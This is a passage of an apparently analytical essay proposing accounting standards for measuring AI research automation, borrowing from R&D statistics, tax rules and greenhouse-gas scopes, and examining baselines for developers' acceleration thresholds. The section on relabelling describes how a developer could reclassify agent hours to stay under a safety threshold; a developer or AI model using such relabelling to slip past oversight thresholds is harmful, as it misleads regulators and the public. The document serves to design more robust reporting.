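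Such differences can cancel out in a total. *A comparison of Census/NSF R&D data vs. Compustat R&D data* (1989) ran several financial models with figures from company accounts for 1975 to 1982, and again with the official survey figures. The results did not differ significantly overall, but they did for certain industries and years. These differences matter less to a government that wants a national total than to someone comparing a handful of AI developers, which are too few for errors to average out.

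Funders and recipients can also report different amounts for the same money. In 2007 the US government reported $127 billion in R&D funding, while the organisations that did the work reported receiving $107 billion, according to the National Science Board. In the 1980s the organisations had reported more than the government. The National Research Council found that these swings closely matched changes in how the surveys were designed and run, which suggests that some of the apparent change in research funding came from the surveys themselves.

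### What the British revision found

In Britain, statisticians could match individual companies across the survey and the tax records. The Office for National Statistics' survey had put business R&D in 2020 at £26.9 billion, while companies' tax claims for the nearest financial year implied £11.2 billion more (ONS, 2022). The amounts correlated well for companies that appeared in both datasets. The main problem was that many companies appeared only in the tax data.

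The ONS drew its sample from companies that earlier business surveys had identified as doing R&D. Those surveys covered every large business but only a random selection of small ones, so many small companies never had a chance to be listed. The method had barely changed since the 1980s, when large firms did most R&D. By 2021 the list represented about 40,000 businesses in Great Britain, while about 84,600 companies in the UK claimed tax relief. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) traces the growth in small-company R&D to a 2015 tax change that made relief more generous for them.

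The ONS used a broader business survey to estimate how many companies did R&D, and raised its own figures separately for each size of company and type of product. It used tax data only to check that companies missed by its R&D survey spent about as much, on average, as those it had covered. The new estimate for 2020 was £43.0 billion, which was £4.9 billion above the tax figure. The old estimate had been £11.2 billion below it.

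Some differences were bound to remain. About 5% of the spending in tax claims for 2019–20 went on overseas work that the survey would not record. The tax authority also estimated that error and fraud accounted for 4.9% of the cost of the relief in 2021–22, and 7.3% in the scheme for smaller companies. The ONS could not say how much of the difference came from companies interpreting the guidance differently. The gap between the two totals has since widened again. The trade association MTA reports a survey total of £55.6 billion for 2024, up 4.5%, which implies about £53.2 billion for 2023. The Accountant reports £46.1 billion for tax claims in 2023–24.

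The good match between the two figures for companies in both datasets is the best evidence that a common definition helps, but two sets of figures can correlate perfectly even if one is always 20% higher. The two figures may also not be independent, because a company that has already prepared a tax claim can copy the number into its survey form. The OECD warns of "many feedback loops" between official reporting and statistics, and advises statisticians to compare their guidance with the tax authorities' guidance.

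Missing small companies would be less of a problem for AI, because there are few frontier developers and they are well known. But a developer could make the same mistake internally if it collected data only from teams known to use agents heavily when reporting began. It would then miss other teams that adopted them later, just as the ONS missed small firms.

### Amazon's argument against drawing a line

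Amazon objected to reporting a separate R&D total. Since its 1999 annual report, it had included R&D in a broader line called "technology and content", according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon Doesn't Believe in Research and Development Spending*. In September 2017 the US securities regulator, the SEC, asked Amazon for the total that ASC 730 requires.

Amazon (2017) replied that it did not manage research separately from other improvements, and that a narrow figure would understate its investment in innovation. It added that the accounting would not change, because the rules for R&D and for internal software both required it to expense these costs. The SEC then asked whether the amount was large enough to matter and whether Amazon could estimate it. If Amazon could not, the SEC wanted it to say so publicly and explain why.

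Amazon (2018) declined that as well, using its voice assistant, Alexa, as an example. Designing and testing the original product had cost less than the continuing work to refine it, which had turned Alexa into a clearly different product. Amazon said any method of separating the two would involve "such subjective judgements that the resulting information would lack relevance". It also reviewed three years of calls with investors and found only one question about R&D. It concluded that the figure was immaterial, and that explaining its absence would only confuse people.

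Amazon (2025) was less reluctant in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren defending tax deductions for R&D, in which it called itself one of the largest R&D spenders, at "tens of billions of dollars each year". A rough total is much easier to produce than an audited one, so the letter does not prove that Amazon could have given the SEC an exact figure in 2018. But it suggests that Amazon objected as much to the purpose of the figure as to the difficulty of calculating it.

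If AI developers make the same argument, the regulator's fallback seems sensible. A developer that cannot separate its research exactly would publish an estimate and its method, or explain publicly why it has neither. The standard would have to make this compulsory and prevent developers from arguing that the figure is immaterial. If the figure also determines when safety obligations apply, how often investors ask about it is a poor guide to its importance.

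### Relabelling at a threshold

Companies have a stronger reason to adjust a figure when something depends on it. China gave large tax cuts to firms that spent at least a certain share of their sales on R&D, a threshold that varied with the firm's size. Suppose the threshold is 4% and a firm with sales of 100 million yuan spends 3.5 million on R&D. If it reclassifies 500,000 yuan of office costs as R&D, it qualifies without doing any more research.

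Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the policy using tax records and the change in incentives at the threshold. Reported R&D rose significantly, partly because firms did more research and partly because they relabelled other expenses as R&D. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported R&D. Unlike a figure from an audit of the firms' books, this estimate depends on the assumptions of an economic model of how firms choose their spending.

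AI developers also face a threshold, but they have a reason to stay below it, because crossing it brings obligations instead of a tax cut. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation "for fear of government intervention". Relabelling would then move agents' work out of R&D. If a rule applied once agents did two hours of R&D for every human hour, the invented developer from the previous section, with 6,000 agent hours and 3,000 human hours, would be exactly at the limit. By reclassifying 300 agent hours of watching training runs as product maintenance, it could lower its ratio to 1.9 and avoid the rule.

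This is an inference from tax behaviour, and developers also have reasons to report high figures. Fast research may impress customers and investors, and companies that sell shares can face lawsuits if they leave out important risks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added its warning about the acceleration threshold to its listing documents a week after the original filing. A developer will most likely use a generous definition in its publicity and a strict one for its threshold.

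Removing the threshold might not help, because in simulations by Chen and colleagues, a threshold encouraged research more effectively than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common. A simpler protection is to also publish the hours that fall outside the definition. Relabelling doesn't change the total, so the invented developer would still have 10,000 agent hours, and readers would see maintenance rise by 300 hours as research fell by 300.

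### Testing tax definitions on the capital share

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use existing tax definitions. The idea comes up in their proposal for a capital share metric, which tracks how far spending shifts from people to computers:

capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

Total spending includes labour, computing and everything else. Chan and colleagues rate the metric highly feasible because companies already track R&D for tax purposes and "standardized tax definitions of R&D could facilitate cross-company comparisons". They consider separating computing from labour costs to be straightforward accounting.

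Tax definitions may help to settle which activities count, but they are much less helpful for settling which costs count. The American research tax credit, in section 41 of the tax code, covers wages, supplies and payments for the use of other people's computers. It does not cover equipment that the company owns and depreciates, meaning that the company charges the purchase price as a cost over several years. In Frascati surveys, companies report the full price of equipment in the year they buy it and leave out depreciation. The United States has not always followed this rule, and in the data that the National Research Council reviewed, American businesses reported depreciation instead.

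These choices matter enormously for AI. Take two developers that each spend $1 billion a year on research staff and use identical amounts of computing for R&D. One rents it for $4 billion a year. The other buys chips for $16 billion, which last four years, so depreciation is also $4 billion a year. Ignoring electricity and other costs, their capital shares would be:

| Cost rule | Developer that rents | Developer that owns, year of purchase | Developer that owns, next three years |
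|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Frascati survey | 80% | 94% | 0% |
| US research tax credit | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The American tax credit rule leaves out depreciation, which makes one of two identical research programmes look fully dependent on human labour. The American rules on deducting research costs do include depreciation, so a standard would have to specify which tax definition it uses even within one country. Britain's two relief schemes also had slightly different rules for research bought abroad.

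Company accounts do best in this example, but they are sensitive to prices. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. If the renting developer had to pay 50% more for the same computers, its capital share would rise from 80% to 86%, even though its agents did no more work. Paying staff in stock causes a similar problem on the labour side. If research staff received another $1 billion in stock, the capital share would be 80% with the stock left out and 67% with it counted.

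Published accounts often do not isolate the right costs either. According to Sacra, which analyses private companies, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure for the first half of the year. The expense includes the cost of serving customers, so if it were used as the numerator, a boom in sales would look like research automation. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, expect the filing to set a precedent for other AI developers that go public, and argue that the SEC should use its power to ask for more detail.

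Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the capital share also rises when a developer trains larger models, a problem that would remain even if developers all counted costs the same way. If the renting developer spent $7 billion on computing instead of $4 billion, and the extra $3 billion all went to a larger training run, its capital share would rise to 88% without any automation. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metric alongside a breakdown of how the developer uses its computers.

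An AI standard could therefore use a tax definition to decide which projects count, but should have its own cost rules. Developers would include in each year's R&D costs all the computing that R&D used, whether rented or owned, valued at the same price per unit in every year they compare. They would list the computing used to run research agents separately from the computing used for training and experiments. The standard could require only the percentages from developers that consider their spending too sensitive to publish.

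## Drawing the company boundary and sorting activity into scopes

Two developers with the same definition of research and the same cost rules can still disagree about whose work to include. A developer may share ventures with other companies, rent agents from rivals, send work to contractors or belong to a larger group. Companies that report emissions under the GHG Protocol handle similar arrangements in two steps. A company first draws its organisational boundary to establish which entities and operations its figures cover. It then sorts emissions into three scopes by how directly it controls their source.

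### The organisational boundary

Under the 2004 rules, a company picks one of three approaches and uses it throughout:

- Equity share: the company counts a share of each operation's emissions equal to its economic interest, which is usually the percentage it owns.
- Financial control: it counts all the emissions of an operation if it can direct the financial and operating policies there for its own economic benefit.
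- Operational control: it counts all the emissions if it has full authority to introduce and carry out its own operating policies there.

Under either form of control, a company normally counts nothing from operations it does not control, even if it owns part of them.

Suppose a developer logs 8,000 agent hours of research in a month, and a joint venture in which it owns 40% logs another 5,000.

| Approach | Hours from the venture | Developer's total |
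|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Operational control, and the developer has it | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Either form of control, and the developer has neither | 0 | 8,000 |

The highest total is more than 60% above the lowest, although everyone agrees on the hours. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* explains that when partners share financial control of a venture, each counts its equity share even under the financial control approach. That would give 10,000 again.

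The boundary's effect on a ratio depends on how automated the venture is. Suppose the developer's staff work 4,000 hours, so its own ratio of agent to human hours is 2.0. If the venture's staff work 2,500 hours, its ratio is also 2.0 and the boundary makes no difference. If they work only 1,000 hours, the developer's ratio is 2.0 without the venture, about 2.3 by equity share and 2.6 with the whole venture. A developer could therefore raise its ratio by taking operational control of a highly automated venture, even if nobody there changed how they worked.

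The two forms of control can also lead to opposite results. In an example from Deloitte, a group owns 75% of a venture and controls its finances, but the other partner sets the operating policies. The group counts all of the venture's emissions under financial control and none under operational control. The reverse is true for another venture, where the group sets the operating policies but lacks financial control.

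Combined totals can also be wrong when owners choose different approaches. Suppose a partner owns the other 60% of the developer's joint venture and uses equity share, so it reports 3,000 hours. If the developer runs the venture and uses operational control, it reports all 5,000, and together they report 8,000 hours for 5,000 hours of work. If the partner runs the venture instead, the developer reports none and 2,000 hours go unreported. If the owners share financial control but the venture sets its own policies, no owner using operational control counts any of its hours. An AI standard should require a jointly owned laboratory of this kind to report for itself.

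The equity share approach would produce odd figures for AI, because large technology companies own minority stakes in developers that compete with their own laboratories. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, would have to add a share of Anthropic's agent hours to its own, although it does not direct Anthropic's research and probably cannot see the logs. A control-based approach avoids this problem.

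### Three scopes, and what they count twice

Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys and uses. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain, from the production of its materials to the use of its products. Scope 3 has 15 categories, and a company may count each emission in only one of them.

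The boundary affects which scope emissions fall into, because operations outside it can still appear in scope 3. A company that owns part of a venture but doesn't control it reports its share of the venture's emissions under investments, the last of the 15 scope 3 categories. In the example, a developer without control would report 8,000 hours of its own and 2,000 on a separate line for investments.

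The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* uses a power station to explain double counting. The station's emissions are scope 1 for the company that generates the power, scope 2 for the company that uses it to run an electrical appliance, and scope 3 for both the appliance's manufacturer and its retailer. If the station emits 100 tonnes to run the appliance, adding up scope 1 across the four companies gives the correct total of 100 tonnes, while adding up all three scopes gives 400.

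The design prevents two kinds of double counting. A company may not count the same emission twice in its own report, and no two companies should report the same emission within scope 1 or within scope 2. As in the joint venture example, the second rule works only if the owners use the same approach to control. Overlap in scope 3 is deliberate, because each company can do something different about the same emission. For example, the generator can burn cleaner fuel, and the manufacturer can design a more efficient appliance. The GHG Protocol therefore advises against adding up scope 3 emissions across companies to get a regional total.

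Gillenwater (2025), in *What is GHG Accounting?*, argues that scope 3 also fails to give comparable totals for companies in the same industry, because nobody has defined where a value chain ends. A cotton farm's value chain, for example, extends to the gas that heats water for washing cotton socks. He wants each industry to agree on a list of processes that all its companies must include. The list should be long enough that a company that outsources as much as possible and one that does everything itself get comparable totals. It can leave out processes that no company in the industry would sensibly take over, and those that are small or too distant for companies to get real data. An industry could also choose boundaries that avoid double counting, so that its companies' totals can be added together.

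This approach suits AI well because agreeing on one list for a handful of developers that do similar work should be much easier than agreeing on lists for every industry.

### The revision of the emissions standard

The emissions rules are about to change. On 29 July 2026, the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would combine their corporate standards into one. The new standard will replace the 2004 rules, the later documents on purchased energy and value chains, and ISO 14064-1. They plan a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. The GHG Protocol had previously expected to publish its revised corporate standard by the end of 2027. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* attributes the delay to the partnership and to nearly 1,100 comments on proposed changes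 to the rules for electricity.

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) still lists the choice between approaches to control as a topic. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) already contains a working group's draft answer. The draft would abolish equity share, which only 2% of the companies that published their emissions through the disclosure organisation CDP used in 2023. It recommends financial control, which it redefines to mean that a company controls whatever it consolidates in its financial statements.

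If this boundary leaves out important operations that the company runs but does not consolidate, the working group recommends that the company report them on a separate line, outside the total. A company could still choose operational control, but it would have to explain why. The group would also change the definition of operational control, replacing "full authority" with the power or practical ability to direct an operation. If several parties are involved, the one with the most power would have control, which should leave fewer ventures that nobody reports.

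According to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #11* (2025), 72% of the subgroup that drafted the package supported it, as did 86% of the full working group and all 11 standards board members who responded. Support for the separate line was less enthusiastic, with a third of the subgroup strongly supporting it and half wanting minor edits.

Other drafts would make scope 3 reporting compulsory and let companies leave out at most 1% of scope 1 emissions, 1% of scope 2 emissions and 5% of the scope 3 emissions that the standard requires them to report. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) adds a sixteenth category for value-chain activities that do not fit the existing 15. All of this may change before the consultation.

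The recommended combination looks like the best model for AI. If the developer in the example runs the joint venture without consolidating it, it would report a total of 8,000 agent hours and list the venture's 5,000 on a separate line. Readers could then compare either the 8,000 or the combined 13,000 with another developer's figure. Where a developer has audited accounts, an auditor has already checked the main boundary, and the developer could not easily redraw it just to improve its research figures. The separate line would cover laboratories the developer runs through contracts. AI reporting should not keep the option to use operational control instead, because two developers with identical ventures could then publish different totals. A developer that buys or sells a laboratory would also need to restate its earlier figures.

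### Research inside and outside the unit

Research statistics use a simpler division. The OECD's Frascati Manual separates internal (intramural) R&D, which an organisation carries out itself, from external (extramural) R&D, which it pays others to carry out. National totals include only internal R&D, regardless of who paid for it. If a developer does $100 million of research itself and pays a university $20 million to do more, the developer reports $100 million internal and $20 million external, and the university reports $20 million internal. The national total is $120 million. Adding the developer's $20 million external figure would count the university's work twice.

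The manual has no equivalent of scope 2. It counts services that an organisation buys to support its own projects as internal costs. It also counts consultants who work within those projects under the organisation's direction as internal costs, although it lists them separately from employees. A rented coding agent resembles such a consultant, because the developer's staff give it tasks and check the results. An outside laboratory that receives a specification and delivers a finished dataset is doing external research, even if it uses the same agent.

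### Candidate scopes for AI research

Nobody seems to have published a set of scopes for AI research, so the scheme in this table is inferred from the rules for emissions accounting and research statistics.

| Scope | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own models | The developer's own models, working in its own research | Its agent debugs the training code for its next model |
| 2. Purchased AI | Other companies' AI services, working in the developer's own research | A rented agent does the same debugging |
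| 3. Outside use | AI that contractors and suppliers use on work for the developer, and outside users' work with the developer's models | A contractor's agents prepare training data, or a university runs experiments with the developer's model |

The speedup from a developer's own models deserves a separate figure because recursive self-improvement would show up there. Purchased AI can speed up research just as much, but the developer's pace then depends on another company's progress.

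Whether an AI system counts under own models or purchased AI should depend on who trained the model. An agent counts under own models if the developer trained the model behind it, even if the agent runs on rented computers or inside another company's coding tool. A downloaded model that someone else trained belongs under purchased AI, even if it was free. A developer that trains a downloaded model further would need a rule for when that model counts as its own.

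Readers could add up the hours under own models and purchased AI across all developers without counting any hour twice, provided the developers all used the same organisational boundary. A developer that sells a coding agent would record its customers' hours under outside use, and only its own research under own models. Emissions scopes lack this advantage, because the same tonne is scope 1 for the power company and scope 2 for its customer.

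Outside use should be split into two lines, because contractors' agents help build the developer's models while most customers' agents do something else. Gillenwater's test of outsourcing shows why contractors need their own line. Suppose one developer's agents spend 3,000 of their 8,000 hours building practice environments for training. A rival does the same work but buys identical environments from a contractor, whose agents also spend 3,000 hours building them. The rival would report only 5,000 hours under "own models", but the contractor line brings its total to 8,000 as well.

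The contractor line should cover work that at least some developers do themselves, such as preparing data, building environments and testing models. It can leave out the agents of a company that supplies steel for data centres. Contractors may not keep suitable logs, so developers would have to require such logs in contracts or estimate the hours.

Under the emissions rule for sold products, a car maker reports in the year of sale all the emissions it expects its cars to cause over their lifetimes. An AI standard should not copy this rule for customers' use of models, because a developer that serves its models online can record actual use each year. The developer often can't tell which customers are doing AI research, so any breakdown of use by purpose would be rough. It should keep the total for all customers clearly separate from its research figures.

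### A rival's agent, a conglomerate and an unreleased model

Suppose a developer's researchers use their own models for 5,000 agent hours a month and a rival's coding agent for 3,000. The developer reports 5,000 under own models and 3,000 under purchased AI, while the rival records the 3,000 under outside use. If the researchers switch to their own models for everything, the own-models figure rises 60%, to 8,000. The total stays at 8,000, so readers can see that the company has replaced a supplier rather than automated more work. A standard should require both the own-models figure and the total, and developers should not quote the growth of one without the other.

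The buyer would have to report these hours, because the seller may see how long its agents run but usually doesn't know whether the work meets the definition of research. The buyer may know less about the running time of these agents than of its own, especially if the service charges by the amount of text processed and doesn't show running time. The standard could require sellers to give business customers the running times, much as an electricity bill shows how much the customer used.

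In a conglomerate, the organisational boundary may be far too wide. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also develops self-driving taxis. In an invented example, a group's AI laboratory logs 8,000 agent hours and 4,000 human hours, a ratio of 2.0. The group's other research teams log 6,000 agent hours and 12,000 human hours. The ratio for the whole group is about 0.9, which understates how automated the laboratory is.

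Reporting only on the laboratory would be too narrow, because it would leave out AI research done in other divisions. Suppose engineers in the group's cloud division spend 1,000 hours on software for training the laboratory's models, with 500 hours of help from agents. Including this work lowers the ratio for AI research from 2.0 to 1.7. The group should therefore draw the boundary around all its divisions and use the definition of AI research to select the relevant projects. An allowance like the 1% in the emissions drafts would spare the group from searching every small division.

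The standard would also have to say what kind of AI it covers. Research on software for self-driving taxis is AI research in the ordinary sense, but if the standard is meant to track how quickly general-purpose models improve, this work should count only when it contributes to those models.

Unreleased models belong under own models, just as a company's generator belongs in scope 1 even if the company sells no electricity. A model's effect on research doesn't depend on whether customers can use it. Leaving unreleased models out would miss some of the most important activity, because the uplift of about 12 times reported by staff at Anthropic is for internal models. A developer could show released and unreleased models on separate lines, though it may object that this reveals when it started using a new model.

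Unreleased models raise another problem because they are often both a tool for research and its subject. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt millions of practice tasks, some of which look exactly like an agent's ordinary work. Suppose that in one month a new model spends 50,000 hours on practice tasks, agents spend 8,000 hours helping with research, and staff work 4,000 hours. Including the practice hours would raise the ratio of agent to human hours from 2.0 to 14.5. The practice is part of the experiment, so its hours should not count as research labour. An AI system that grades the attempts is harder to classify, because people used to do some of this grading. The simplest solution would be to report automated grading on its own line.

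### Hours add up, but speedups do not

The scopes work for emissions because tonnes can be added together, whether they come from a boiler or a lorry. A company can count 40% of a venture's emissions as its own or add its figures to a competitor's. Agent hours can also be added, but labour uplift and progress speedup are ratios, so they cannot be added across companies.

Labour uplift is a ratio, so it cannot be scaled by an ownership stake or added across teams. If a venture gains nothing from AI, its uplift is 1. An owner with a 40% stake cannot report 40% of that, because an uplift of 0.4 would mean that AI had made the work much slower. To combine two teams with uplifts of 2 and 4, a developer needs each team's human hours and an estimate of how many hours the same work would have taken without AI. If both teams work 100 hours, the estimates are 200 and 400 hours, and the combined uplift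 is 600 ÷ 200, or 3. If the team with the higher uplift works 300 hours instead, the combined uplift is 1,400 ÷ 400, or 3.5.

An organisational boundary can therefore apply to uplift, as long as the developer adds up the hours before dividing. Splitting the uplift between the developer's own models and purchased AI is much harder. Suppose researchers have an uplift of 3 with both their own models and a rival's agent, and would have 2.8 with either one alone, because each could take over most of the other's work. Removing either one lowers the uplift by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 2. Neither has a fixed share of the uplift, so the scopes can divide up hours, computing and spending, but not the speedup.

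Progress speedups are even harder to combine across companies. If three developers separately discover the same training method, their research hours can be summed, but the field gains only one method. A method that one developer publishes can also make its rivals' capability scores rise faster without any extra automation of their own. Developers should report progress speedup once for each family of models, outside the scopes, and list the research hours behind it by scope.

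## Choosing the baseline: an earlier period or a case without AI

A speedup compares one pace with another, so developers who agree on definitions and boundaries can still report different figures if they choose different baselines. One may use an earlier period, as METR did for Anthropic, and another may use an imagined case without AI, as Anthropic did in its August report. A company's records show its earlier pace, but not the pace it would have had without AI.

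### Base years and restatement

Under the GHG Protocol's 2004 standard, a company chooses a base year with verifiable data, explains the choice, and measures later emissions against it. It may average several years if a single one would be unusual. It must also recalculate its base-year emissions if one of these events has a significant effect on them:

- it buys, sells or merges with a business, or moves activities in or out of the company
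- it changes its calculation method or obtains better data
- it discovers errors

Suppose a developer logged 1,000 agent hours a month in its base year and then buys a laboratory that logged 500 a month in the same year. Together they now log 9,000 a month. Agent use has grown ninefold against the original base year, but sixfold against the recalculated base of 1,500, which includes the laboratory's hours. Ordinary growth does not trigger a recalculation. If the laboratory opened after the base year, the base therefore stays at 1,000, as if the developer had built the laboratory itself.

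The GHG Protocol lets each company decide how large a change must be before it recalculates its base-year emissions. California's former emissions registry set the level at 10% of base-year emissions, and the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, uses 5%. Even 5% is too loose for AI, because a speedup of 1.9 becomes 2.0 if the baseline falls by 5%. An AI standard should require recalculation whenever it would change the published figure or move it across a threshold.

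Financial reporting treats better data differently. Under IAS 8, the international standard on changes and errors in accounts, a company that revises an estimate in light of better data, such as how long a machine will last, changes only its figures for the current and future years. It restates the earlier years it shows for comparison when it corrects a material error or adopts a new accounting policy, in the latter case as if it had always used that policy.

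The GHG rule suits a capability index better. Adding harder benchmarks to an index, or changing how it weights them, can change the scores of old models. A developer that used the new method only for recent models would be dividing a slope on one scale by a slope on another.

Under IAS 8, companies also may not use hindsight when they restate old figures, and they need not restate figures they cannot work out after every reasonable effort. A developer cannot ask its staff of 2024 how much AI was helping them, so a survey that starts in 2026 has no earlier baseline. A developer can run an old model on a new benchmark only if it still has the model, so a standard should require developers to keep their baseline models in working order.

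### The baselines that developers use now

The developers' own safety rules already contain baselines, and they differ in both the period and the thing that has to speed up.

| Source | Baseline | What speeds up | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | AI progress | Threshold of 2× |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 | The pace expected without significant AI contributions, and the fastest sustained pace observed without them | Aggregate capabilities | Threshold of 2× against both |
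| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Time needed for a new generation of models | Threshold of 5×, sustained for several months |
| METR's assessment | March 2024 to October 2025 | Capabilities on well-specified tasks | Finding of about 2× |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace in one year. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, so that effective compute grew ninefold, doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress.

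Anthropic (2026) made that clarification in April, explaining that readers could have taken the February wording to mean either capabilities or productivity, and said that the new text did not significantly change the policy. By July, the definition also no longer included the years 2018 to 2024. The "fastest rate of extended progress", which has to cover at least three model generations, will usually be higher than the average over a long period, so the threshold is probably harder to reach than before. Under rules like those in IAS 8, Anthropic would have had to show its figures against both baselines.

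The July wording also combines the two kinds of baseline. Suppose a developer's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 10 index points a year. It has since hired more people and bought more computers, so it would expect 14 points a year today without AI. With AI, it gains 21. That is 2.1 times the earlier pace but only 1.5 times the pace expected without AI, so the developer has not met the threshold.

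METR's figure of 1.9 is mainly evidence about how the current pace compares with an earlier one. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is right only if Anthropic's pace without AI would be close to its earlier pace. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which supports this assumption, but growth in hiring and in compute for experiments would count against it.

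METR's baseline period may also have included significant AI contributions, since researchers already used coding assistants in 2025. If these raised Anthropic's pace by 10%, a speedup of 1.9 against that period would be about 2.1 against a period without them. OpenAI's framework has a similar problem. Its threshold for a lower level than the one in the table is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. The comparison is with researchers in 2024, who also had AI tools. If those tools gave an uplift of 1.2 and today's give 3, both measured against no AI, the gain since 2024 is 2.5.

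People who repeat a speedup often change its baseline without noticing. METR's baseline is the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, but Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is working "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". A year before that article was November 2025, when the faster pace had already begun on METR's trend line, so the comparison, taken literally, would give a speedup of about 1.

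Comparing each year with the one before can also hide a large change. The GHG Protocol allows this rolling base year as an alternative to a fixed one. Suppose a developer gains 10 points in the first year, and its yearly gain grows by half every year after that. In the fourth year it gains almost 34 points, or 3.4 times its original pace. With a rolling baseline, it would report 1.5 every year and never reach a threshold of 2. Safety thresholds therefore need a fixed baseline.

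### How much the choice of period matters

If an index now rises by 24 points a year and rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period, the speedup is 2.4. If the developer instead picks a later baseline period, when the index rose by 16 points a year, the speedup is 1.5.

The choice of baseline can change a figure this much in real data too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers started training reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. At the end of 2025, a developer that had matched the best models throughout could have reported a speedup of 1.9 against the two years before the change, or about 1 against the period after it.

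Giving everyone the same dates would not fully solve the problem. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's public models show no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. He suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale training of reasoning models, a year apart.

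Suppose he is right, and the new training method raised each developer's pace from 10 to 20 points a year. One adopted it in October 2024 and the other in October 2025. The late adopter spent all of METR's baseline period at the old pace, so its speedup is 2. The early adopter spent 7 months of the period at the old pace and 12 at the new one, so its average was about 16 points a year and its speedup is 1.2. Both made the same discovery and now progress equally fast, but the late adopter appears to be accelerating much more.

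Even with fixed dates, METR's results depend heavily on other choices. According to Brinsa, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's team did not fully agree on its headline judgement of about 2, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

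The difficulty assumption matters because nobody can check directly whether ten index points between weak models represent as much progress as ten between strong ones. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, is the same amount in every year. Suppose models gained 10 points a year in the baseline period and now gain 15 a year, near the top of the scale. If all points represent equal progress, the speedup is 1.5. If points near the top represent a third more progress than those lower down, it is 2, and if they represent a third less, it is 1.

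The shape of the trend line is another choice. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with the help of an AI model. One version replaces the single change of slope in October 2025 with a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a steeper slope. The new slope is 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it begins ten weeks later to give researchers time to learn to use the model. These are rough refits of a published chart, but it is fair to ask whether a one-off jump should count as acceleration. If a developer gains its usual 10 points in a year plus 8 from a single larger model, its gain that year is 1.8 times the usual one, but the next year's gain may be back at 10.

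Developers would also need a common rule for dating their models. METR could place unreleased models on the timeline by the date most Anthropic employees got access to them. If a developer releases two models a year apart and the second scores 12 points higher, its pace is 12 points a year when both are dated by release. If it switches to internal access dates for the second model, and employees got access three months before release, its pace becomes 16 points a year, a speedup of a third that comes only from the change in dating.

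A standard can settle most of this by convention. It would fix the baseline dates, the version of the index, the rule for dating models and the method for fitting the trend, and require developers to repeat the calculation with a few listed alternatives. Developers should also publish the slope for each period. A reader who sees slopes of 10, 16 and 24 points a year can calculate both ratios, 2.4 and 1.5, and need not accept either baseline.

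### Accounting for something that did not happen

None of these conventions would establish how fast a developer would have progressed without AI. Similarly, an emissions inventory can show that a company's emissions have fallen by 20% since the base year, but not whether its climate policy or a weak economy caused the drop.

Carbon accounting has a separate method for estimating the effect of an action. If someone protects a forest or replaces smoky stoves, the benefit is the difference between actual emissions and what they would have been otherwise. These avoided emissions can be sold as carbon credits to companies offsetting their own emissions. The GHG Protocol keeps avoided emissions out of a company's three scopes and covers them in a standard for projects, published in 2005.

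The project standard starts from a baseline scenario, a description of what would most likely have happened if nobody had considered climate change. To construct it, the project's owner can list the realistic alternatives to the project, examine the barriers and benefits of each, and pick the most likely one. Alternatively, the owner can calculate a typical emission rate from comparable facilities and use it as the baseline for every similar project. The project's emissions reduction is the baseline emissions minus the actual emissions, adjusted for side effects elsewhere.

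A reduction is additional if it would not have happened anyway. If a wind farm would have been profitable without credits, the owner would have built it anyway, and paying for its avoided emissions does not reduce emissions. The project standard does not require a separate test of additionality, because a correct baseline scenario would already include the wind farm and so show no reduction. Whether additionality is judged correctly therefore depends entirely on the baseline scenario, and the people who want the credits usually write it.

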